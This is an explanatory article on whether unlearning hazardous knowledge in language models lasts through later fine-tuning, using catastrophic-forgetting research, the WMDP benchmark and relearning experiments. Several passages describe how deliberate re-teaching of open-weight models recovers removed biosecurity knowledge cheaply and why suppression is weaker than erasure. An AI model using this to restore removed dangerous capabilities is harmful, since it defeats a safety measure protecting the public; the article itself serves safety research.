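# Catastrophic forgetting and whether the unlearning of dangerous knowledge lasts

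## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained AI model without changing its other abilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from so much text that they also absorb material their developers would rather leave out, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. A developer who finds such knowledge in a finished model can train the model further until it stops giving the answers. But models are usually trained again after that, as companies adapt them to their own work, developers update them, and some people try to remove their safeguards. The question is whether the dangerous knowledge is still gone after this later training.

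Research on continual learning, the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, has dealt with a related problem since the 1980s. A network that trains on new data can lose much of what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Unlearning deliberately causes the kind of loss that continual learning tries to prevent, and the worry is that this loss may not last. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, therefore include resistance to relearning among the criteria for judging an unlearning method.

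### Weights, training and the three steps

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number for how badly the prediction turned out, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. The gradient holds one number per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss,

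new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient,

and repeats this over batch after batch of text. The rule takes account only of the current batch. Nothing in it guards what earlier batches put into the weights.

Pretraining is the long first run of this procedure, on a very large and general collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, for a shorter time and on a narrower set of examples.

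An unlearned model goes through three steps. Pretraining teaches it some knowledge, K. Unlearning, U, removes or hides K. Later training, B, follows. U requires a forget set, texts that contain K, and normally a retain set, texts on which performance should stay the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) writes unlearning as f_unlearn = U(f_base, D_forget, D_retain), where f_base is the model before unlearning and D_forget and D_retain are the two sets. In practice, U is often fine-tuning with an altered loss. B therefore changes the same weights that U adjusted, by much the same rule, and nothing built into B preserves the adjustment.

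### Who does the later training

B can be harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that organisations routinely fine-tune models on internal documents for some specialised task, with no interest in K. B can also be continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on a large body of new general text, perhaps to add a language or more recent events. This costs far more than fine-tuning, so it is done mainly by the original developer or another company with a lot of hardware, and a few documents about K may slip unnoticed into that much text. Finally, B can be deliberate re-teaching, in which somebody trains the model on the removed subject to get K back. Attackers have an obvious motive to do this, and safety researchers do it as a test.

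How easily any of this happens depends on whether the model's weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on any data, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Deliberate re-teaching can also take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs on 305 million tokens of biology text in about 17 hours, using two Nvidia processors. People already modify open models for harmful purposes. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that several image models have been fine-tuned to generate illegal content. Open models lag the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

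A hosted model stays on its owner's servers, and customers can train it only if the owner sells fine-tuning as a service. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning as a safeguard for this arrangement. The provider can apply U after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into use, so that no later training follows U. Fine-tuning services are becoming scarcer. OpenAI's fine-tuning platform is closed to new users, according to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and active customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft has kept training open for current customers of two older OpenAI models; davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, mentioned hundreds of customers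 using fine-tuned versions. Where customers cannot train a hosted model, B can come only from the provider's own updates.

### Three outcomes and a model for comparison

There are three possible outcomes after B. K may still be absent, in which case the model fails questions about K and would have to learn it from scratch. K may have returned even though B did not contain it, which is called benign relearning. Or the model may still fail questions about K but, when taught K again, learn it faster than a model that was never taught it. This head start is called savings.

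A test given straight after B cannot distinguish true absence from savings, because the model fails the questions in both cases. The difference appears only when someone teaches the model K and measures how much training it takes. That measurement means little without a baseline, because there is no way to judge whether recovering K in 200 steps, for example, is fast. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with using relearning time as a test.

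The natural baseline is a never-exposed reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call it an oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The two models should have had the same amount of training, because otherwise a difference in learning speed might only reflect a difference in training. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter discarded every document with enough suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remainder to match the unfiltered model's total number of tokens.

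The reference model may still contain some knowledge of K. Retraining from scratch leaves out only the documents that somebody has identified, and a capable model may infer part of K from the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the customary phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks when discussing such retraining.

Savings are evidence against erasure because, if one model needs less training than another to learn K and the comparison is fair, the advantage must come from something already in its weights. The obvious candidate is a remnant of K. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that leaves hardly any other explanation. They pretrained a small model on English and Korean text and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs until the two were practically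 indistinguishable. By any behavioural test, it had unlearned Korean perfectly. Yet when both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Since the outputs of all three models had matched before the Korean training, the first model's head start came from what remained in its weights from bilingual pretraining.

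Experiments with image classifiers show why the reference model is needed. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), small networks for recognising handwritten digits scored zero on the images they were meant to forget, after any of four unlearning methods. Refitting only the last layer brought accuracy on those images back to between 95% and 99%, but a network retrained without the images also reached 95% this way, so the recovery alone doesn't show that unlearning failed. The networks differed more clearly when a single linear transformation mapped each one's next-to-last layer onto that of the original network. The unlearned networks then recovered 84% to 97% of the forgotten images, against 59% for the retrained one.

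Slow relearning is weaker evidence of erasure than fast relearning is of retained knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that some methods set out to make fine-tuning slower or harder, which can leave K in the model but make it harder to recover. In *UNO* (2025), which tested models that generate images, results also differed by data set. Every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained reference did with handwritten digits, and more with photographs of faces. Erasure alone cannot explain why a model relearns more slowly than one that never saw the data, so something else must also affect the speed.

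### Suppression and erasure

The outcomes matter because they bear on what U did. Suppression stops K from showing in the outputs while K remains in the weights. Erasure takes it out of the weights. Deeb and Roger give erasure an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the answer. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. U has erased the fact if and only if

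I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Put differently, had the true answer been 1949 and the training text said so, the unlearned weights would show no predictable difference. If even a very thorough inspection of the weights could favour one year over the other, some of the fact is still there.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so researchers have to infer it from experiments, of which further training is among the most informative. The definition also makes erasure a demanding goal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee, and it presents methods that aim only at suppression as more practical. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model whose provider controls every later change,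 but it is a much weaker protection for an open-weight model.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most experiments on dangerous knowledge need a test that researchers can share without spreading the knowledge itself. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), Li and colleagues' set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed any they judged sensitive. To check the proxy, they kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning.

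Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. In an early version of the paper, unlearning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, the share it can answer is (score − 25) / 75. By this estimate, the share of biology questions Zephyr-7B could answer fell from roughly 54% to 6%.

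That assumption can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, which the formula would convert into 28% knowledge of biology. They therefore also used a reduced set of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a separate version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

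Even a clean WMDP score has limits. Li and colleagues concede that a model with a high score may be unable to combine facts into the steps of an attack, and that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks. They also hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, but for an unlearned one it assumes that unlearning removed the knowledge, which is the point in dispute. Their appendix reports a counterexample in which they applied unlearning to another model, Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text and saw its score on the cybersecurity questions recover. WMDP measures only how a model currently answers one format of question, so it cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or suppressed.

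### Forgetting as a number

The basic measure of forgetting in continual learning is a model's performance on task A before it trains on task B, minus its performance on A afterwards. If a model answers 80% of A's questions correctly before training on B and 55% after, it has forgotten 25 percentage points. A negative result means that training on B improved the model's performance on A.

With a longer sequence of tasks, "before" becomes ambiguous. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, subtract the accuracy reached immediately after training on a task from the final accuracy on that task, then average the differences over the earlier tasks. The result is backward transfer, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure the drop from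 the best accuracy the model ever had on the task. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. The model has forgotten 0.2 measured from the starting value, or 0.3 measured from the peak. Both versions remain in use, for instance in *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026), and they give values of the same size when accuracy on each task is highest right after training on it.

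The two measures of forgetting disagree badly when relearning follows unlearning. Suppose a model scores 65% on questions about K after pretraining, 29% after U and 60% after B. Forgetting across B alone is 29 − 60 = −31 points, a gain that a continual-learning researcher would welcome as positive backward transfer. Forgetting from the peak is 65 − 60 = 5 points, which is all that remains of the 36-point drop that U produced.

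## Why training on new data overwrites old abilities

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add, and found that it forgot the first sums it had learned almost as soon as it started learning new ones. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network, which had 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on problems involving a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes. They then trained it on problems involving a two and kept testing it on the ones. A single pass through the twos cut accuracy on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten and zero after fifteen.

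Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning in such networks, but they tended to think the effect was mild. People forget more gradually than these networks do. French cites a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers lost the first list only gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task forgot abruptly.

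Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. Two problems had appeared in both sets, so they kept 1 + 2 only in the ones and 2 + 1 only in the twos, leaving 16 problems in each. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones the network answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the effect but thought it less general than McCloskey and Cohen had suggested, because it depended on a strict schedule of all the ones, then all the twos. When McCloskey and Cohen had mixed all the addition problems together, the network learned them all. So some weights solved both sets, but training on the twos alone did not lead to them.

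The network's coding of numbers helps to explain the damage. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and consecutive digits shared two of the three. The problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 therefore had six of their seven active input units in common but needed different answers, so a weight change that corrected the second answer usually disturbed the first. Giving each problem its own units would reduce this interference, but a network needs shared weights to apply what it learned from one example to another. French reports that sparser codes, with fewer units active at a time, reduced the interference, but the networks then generalised less well to new examples.

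### One training step and its effect on the old task

The size of the disturbance follows from the update rule. Let L_A be the loss on the old task and L_B the loss on the new one, with gradients g_A and g_B at the current weights θ, and let η be the learning rate. One step of training on B gives the new weights

θ′ = θ − η g_B.

For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient times the distance moved, added up over all the weights. For the old task this gives

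L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ g_A · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_A · g_B).

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Training on B uses only g_B, so the sign of the product depends on chance and on how similar the tasks are.

Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and an old-task gradient g_A = (2, 1). If the new task's gradient is g_B = (1, 1), the inner product is 3, and a training step on the new task lowers the old loss by about 0.3. If g_B = (−2, 1), the product is −4 + 1 = −3, and the old loss rises by about 0.3. The gradients have the same sign for the second weight, but their opposite signs for the first have a larger effect. If g_B = (1, −2), the product is zero and the old loss stays the same to a first approximation, even though both weights have moved. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing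 Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines a positive product as transfer and a negative one as interference.

Language models show the pattern too. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), researchers sorted questions by whether a model answered them correctly, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. Some of the questions it had mastered had gradients that conflicted with the new material, and the researchers divided these into thirds by the strength of the conflict. Most of the forgetting occurred in the third with the strongest conflict, and little in the third with the weakest.

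If the model has fully learned A, it sits at a minimum of L_A, where g_A is zero, so the formula predicts no change in L_A. That holds only for the first step. Suppose L_A = 5w₁² + 0.05w₂², which is lowest when both weights are zero. Once training on B has increased w₁ to 0.1, g_A is (1, 0), and any step that increases w₁ further raises L_A. Starting from the minimum, L_A can only rise, and how much depends on which weights move. Moving w₁ by 1 adds 5 to L_A, while moving w₂ by 1 adds 0.05.

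The approximation also predicts a whole training run poorly, though it describes the direction of a single small step well. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) took a set of facts and measured how far each correct answer was ahead of its strongest rival, and how small weight changes altered that lead. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, their first-order predictions of these changes had a correlation of at least 0.974 with the measured changes at the standard learning rate. But five predictions of forgetting based on the same approximation failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation. The optimisers commonly used for language models also combine the current gradient with an average of earlier ones, and *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026)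 shows that this accumulated history can raise the old loss even when the current gradient would lower it.

### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on pairs of tasks and at first got results that seemed contradictory. Similarity between the tasks reduced forgetting in one experiment and increased it in another. In the first, a network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. In the other, a network learned two animals and two objects together and then trained on two new objects. It forgot the old objects more than the animals.

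Their explanation starts with the part of the network that does the forgetting. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their values before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy, and resetting the layers nearest the input did far less. They therefore treated the network as a fixed set of features, with only the last layer still learning. In this simplified model, a training step on one new image x′ changes the output for an old image x by

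Δf(x) = −η Θ(x, x′) e(x′).

Here e(x′) is the slope of the new loss with respect to the output for x′, which is roughly the correction needed for the new image. Θ(x, x′) is the overlap between the two images, calculated by multiplying each feature's value on x by its value on x′ and adding up the products.

Serious forgetting occurs when the old and new tasks are moderately similar, because it requires enough overlap to change the old outputs and enough disagreement to make them worse. If the tasks are very different, the overlap is close to zero and the old outputs hardly change. If they are nearly identical, the overlap is large, but the network already gives the outputs the new task requires, so the corrections are small or helpful.

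Forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's features, which may differ from how similar they look to a person. The network in the first experiment had been trained only on objects, and nothing in that training pushed it to represent animals differently, so its features for the two overlapped even though they required different outputs. Training on the four-way task had already led the second network to separate animals from objects. To test this explanation, Ramasesh and colleagues added a category of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged the network to give unfamiliar images different features, and forgetting fell. They also blended the second task's images with the first task's in varying proportions, and forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend. These were small networks sorting small photographs, so we can't tell from the experiments how similar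 a network's features for virology and general biology, for instance, would be.

### Replay

Replay mixes examples of the old task into the training on the new one. If both count equally, each step follows g_A + g_B, and the change in the old loss becomes

−η (g_A · g_B + g_A · g_A).

The added term, g_A · g_A, is never negative, so it always acts to lower the old loss. In the conflicting example above it equals 5, which outweighs the −3, and the old loss falls by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.3. The new loss also falls by 0.2, compared with 0.5 without replay. The combined gradient is (0, 2), so the weight on which the two gradients have opposite signs stays where it is, and only the other weight changes.

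Replay needs old data or a good substitute. Riemer and colleagues keep a small memory in which every past example had an equal chance of being stored. Training on this memory approximates training on all the data at once only to the extent that the memory is representative. An older method, which French credits to Robins (1995), needs no old data. Before the new training starts, one feeds the network random inputs, records its outputs, and replays these pairs later. This works less well than replaying real examples. Language models can write much better substitutes, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

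Gradient Episodic Memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with their measure of forgetting, uses stored examples differently. It computes g_A from them and changes the step only when the inner product is negative, choosing the nearest direction that no longer conflicts. In the example, it would replace (−2, 1) with (−0.8, 1.6), whose inner product with g_A is zero. Some forgetting, proportional to the square of the learning rate, can remain after such a correction, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes for a related method.

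Plain replay is the remedy that has lasted. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting in language models, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, says it is widely used in continued pretraining. One team in the survey adapted Llama 2 to Japanese by training it on a mixture of Japanese and English. Replay may also help the model learn the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made the model up to 2.06 times as data-efficient at learning the target material.

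### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the old weights themselves, so it needs no old examples during the new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

Here θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on A, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters to A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and is estimated by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i over examples of A. Near a minimum of the loss, this average approximates how steeply the loss curves as the weight changes.

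In the valley from the earlier example, the curvatures are 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Suppose B requires only that the two weights add up to 1. Plain training from (0, 0) moves both equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), which adds 1.26 to the loss on A. Training with a light EWC penalty stops at roughly (0.01, 0.99), which solves B almost as well and adds only 0.05. With a penalty equally strong on both weights, training would still move them equally, so it could protect A only by leaving B largely unlearned.

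Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of different pixel shuffles. A uniform penalty preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but kept it from learning the second properly, whereas EWC allowed both. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent trained without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, while an agent trained with it learned several. EWC relies on task B having a solution close to the solution for task A, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought likely because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well.

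EWC therefore relies on a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each, both available before the old data go away. It has done less well on recent models. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model for images and text, trained on four tasks in turn with standard EWC, lost 90.66% of what it had gained on the second task. A revised version reduced this to 27.48%. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in continued pretraining of language models, EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired learning of the new material. Researchers still use EWC, for example on a 60-million-weight language model in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), but in language-model research it now seems to serve mostly as a point of comparison.

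### Lower learning rates

Lowering the learning rate can reduce forgetting without any information about the old task, although it shouldn't help according to the first-order formula. Halving η halves the harm to A per step, but it also halves the progress on B, so the same progress takes twice as many steps and does the same total harm. The benefit must come from effects the formula leaves out, such as large steps overshooting where the loss curves sharply.

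Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a fixed loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same loss. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, lowering it further only increased the number of steps in proportion. With replay, they could use a high rate and still avoid most of the forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the learning rate in 1989, and it didn't solve their problem either.

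Slowing only some of the weights can achieve more. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces forgetting to the output weights of tokens that never appear in the new text. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients can move a long way. A constant called ε limits this movement. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable. The method needed no old data and did not worsen learning of the new task, in tests on models with up to 12 billion weights.

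### When the thing to keep is an absence

The same formula applies to unlearning. Let L_K be the loss on text that contains the dangerous knowledge K, with gradient g_K. Unlearning typically includes a term that raises L_K or otherwise disrupts the model's answers about K. Later training, B, drops that term, and each of its steps changes L_K by about −η (g_K · g_B). *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) attributes catastrophic forgetting to the absence of old-task gradients during new training, and B likewise lacks the unlearning gradients. Refusals trained into a model are no better protected against later training.

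When an old task is fully learned, its loss is at a minimum, so further changes to the weights can only raise it. But after U has raised L_K, K is no longer at a minimum, and any training step whose gradient points partly in the same direction as g_K lowers L_K again. Ordinary biology text shares features with text about pathogens, so training on it could produce such gradients even if it doesn't contain K, which would be benign relearning. Its gradients could also point the other way and raise L_K further.

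Training on harmless text cannot supply a missing fact, though. If the weights after U and the data in B hold no information about the fact, even in combination, the weights after B won't hold any either. L_K might still fall a little because the model has become better at biology in general, but the specific answer would not return. An erased fact therefore needs protection only against data that carry it, whereas almost any training could bring back a suppressed one.

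Replay protects an old skill by training the model again on questions with their right answers. Keeping K unlearned this way would require training on questions about K paired with whatever the unlearned model now produces, such as a refusal or an even spread over the possible answers. Whoever does the later training would then need a collection of prompts about dangerous material. This would preserve only the outputs for those prompts and similar ones, which amounts to maintaining suppression. Ordinary replay could teach K again, because the original pretraining text contains K unless somebody has filtered it out.

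To preserve unlearning, a weight penalty would have to pull the weights back to their values after unlearning, and pull hardest on the weights that matter most to the dangerous biology knowledge. It isn't obvious how to measure that importance. The Fisher information approximates the curvature of a loss near its minimum, but unlearning may have moved the model well away from the minimum of the loss on the dangerous knowledge. When computed from the unlearned model's own outputs, the Fisher information measures how easily small weight changes alter those outputs. If the model refuses with near certainty, its outputs may appear insensitive to almost every weight, so the penalty would be weak on the very weights through which the knowledge could return. Importance values from before unlearning might be a better guide, since they would identify the weights the knowledge used to depend on. But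 other biology knowledge probably depends on many of the same weights, and a strong penalty on them would make it harder for the model to learn anything new in biology.

A low learning rate avoids these problems, but it slows both the return of K and the learning of B. Whoever runs the later training decides whether to use any of these remedies. A company that updates its own hosted model can adopt them, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to recover K has a strong incentive to leave them out.

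## Whether larger models forget less

The original developer chooses a model's size before any later training, so if larger models forgot less, they would keep more of their old abilities even when nobody took precautions. Some studies have reported that larger models forget less, others that they forget more, and others that size makes no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

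### Evidence from image classifiers

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) make the best-known case that larger models forget less, in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They tested vision transformers, which apply the basic design of language models to images, with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters (weights). They also tested five ResNets, an older design, with 14 to 62.6 million parameters. They pretrained every model on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories.

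Each model then learned two tasks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Task A was to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. This setup is called split CIFAR-10. Each task had its own output layer, so any forgetting of A had to come from changes in the layers the tasks shared.

A model that hardly learns B will also hardly forget A, so comparing only how much models of different sizes forget can be unfair. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore trained each model on B at several learning rates and recorded its accuracy on both tasks during training. They then found the best accuracy on B that the model reached at each level of accuracy on A, and called the resulting curve the forgetting frontier. Suppose one checkpoint of a model scores 95% on A and 90% on B, a second scores 92% and 94%, and a third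 scores 90% and 93%. The third is not on the frontier, because the second beats it on both tasks. A model with a higher frontier can learn more of B for the same drop in accuracy on A.

The frontier improved steadily with size. The smallest vision transformer lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on A while learning B, and the largest lost less than half a percent. In earlier experiments on split CIFAR-10, a ResNet without this pretraining had lost close to 40%. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the loss to 20%, and replay reduced it to 5%. The largest transformer also learned ten tasks in a row from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and lost only 1.8% per task on average. Size also helped on six other data sets, including house numbers and clip art, though less consistently among the smaller ResNets.

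Without pretraining, larger models did not forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets on the same two tasks from random weights and found roughly the same frontier at every size. Pretrained models also reach higher accuracy on task A, which might have explained their advantage. To test this, the researchers stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets early, so that both groups had the same accuracy on A, and the pretrained ones still forgot much less. Lee (2024), in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, likewise found no steady benefit of size in ResNets trained from scratch with a small replay memory. The largest ResNet forgot the most when it trained on the data only once, but did comparatively well when it trained on the data repeatedly.

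### Why pretrained models might interfere less

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models represent different classes in more separate ways. Serious forgetting requires some overlap between the features of old and new images, as the earlier experiments on task similarity indicated. To measure the overlap between classes A and B, they used

S_AB = Σ (f(a) · f(b))² / √[Σ (f(a) · f(a′))² × Σ (f(b) · f(b′))²].

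Here f(a) is the list of feature values the network computes for an image a, just before its output layer. The numerator multiplies the features of every image in A with those of every image in B, squares the results and adds them up. The denominator does the same within each class, which keeps S_AB between 0 and 1. When S_AB is 0, the two sets of features are orthogonal (at right angles).

The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one of the same size. The overlap decreased with size among the pretrained models but showed no clear trend among the ResNets trained from scratch. Forgetting followed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, since nobody changed the overlap while holding everything else fixed, and Ramasesh and colleagues call the overlap a partial explanation.

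### Forgetting what pretraining taught

The frontiers describe how well a model keeps a task that it learned after pretraining, but the knowledge that developers want to unlearn usually comes from pretraining itself. An appendix to the 2022 study has some evidence on this, because Ramasesh and colleagues retested the models on ImageNet-21k after fine-tuning. Most had lost a great deal of accuracy. The largest vision transformer fell from 47.7% to 43.0% after training on CIFAR-10, and to 30.2% after training on house numbers. The smallest fell from 27.2% to 18.6% and 0.9%, respectively. Size helped here as well, but it did not reliably protect pretraining knowledge. The largest ResNet, with 62.6 million parameters, fell from 44.6% to 0.3% after training on house numbers.

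Only one experiment, also in an appendix, used language models. Ramasesh and colleagues took models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, trained them for 1,500 steps on film reviews and then for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. But a larger language model predicts both kinds of text better to begin with, so a higher combined score does not by itself mean it forgot less. The improvement also lacked the regular mathematical form they had found with images. They describe these results as preliminary.

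### Language models that forget more as they grow

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. After each task they tested the models' general abilities and calculated the drop as a percentage of the original score. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the average drop grew from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

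The measure exaggerates the effect of size, because random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. By the end of the sequence, the smallest model had fallen from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. All four models finished close to the guessing score, and the largest fell further because it started higher, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The largest model lost 92% of its margin above 25%, and the other three lost all of theirs. On the reading comprehension test, whose questions also have four options, counting only this margin reverses the trend, with the smallest model losing 81% and the largest 66%.

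Luo and colleagues trained every model size with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, rather than matching the models' performance on the new tasks. They report new-task scores for only two of the BLOOMZ sizes, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. These scores are close, with the larger model slightly ahead on four of the five tasks.

A later experiment provides stronger evidence that larger models can forget more. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 examples of one writing task at a time. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Averaged over six general benchmarks, the model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 9.3 points (19% of its original score) and the one with 14 billion lost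 20.9 (31%). Both improved on the new tasks by similar amounts, 2.3 and 2.9 points. After fine-tuning, the larger model scored slightly below the smaller model's original score.

But Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, which they chose in trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, and it may have been too high for the larger ones. They also repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. At a moderate strength, the penalty cut forgetting to 2 points or less at every size, with no clear trend, while the average gain on the new tasks fell from 2.5 points to 1.8. The largest model could therefore learn most of what the tasks required while losing far less than 20 points.

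In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes. For each size, they plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy on chemistry and the average score on older benchmarks, much like a forgetting frontier. The larger models started from higher scores, but the trade-off looked the same, and high accuracy on chemistry required a substantial loss on the older benchmarks at every size. This is the fairest comparison among the language-model experiments so far, though it covers only one new task. The paper cites Luo and colleagues among those who found that larger models forget less, but Luo and colleagues reported that larger models forget more.

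The main finding of *RL's Razor* suggests why size might matter so little here. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own successful answers. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58% in the small network. On this view, a larger model forgets less only if it can learn the task with a smaller change in its outputs, and supervised fine-tuning isn't designed to find the smallest change.

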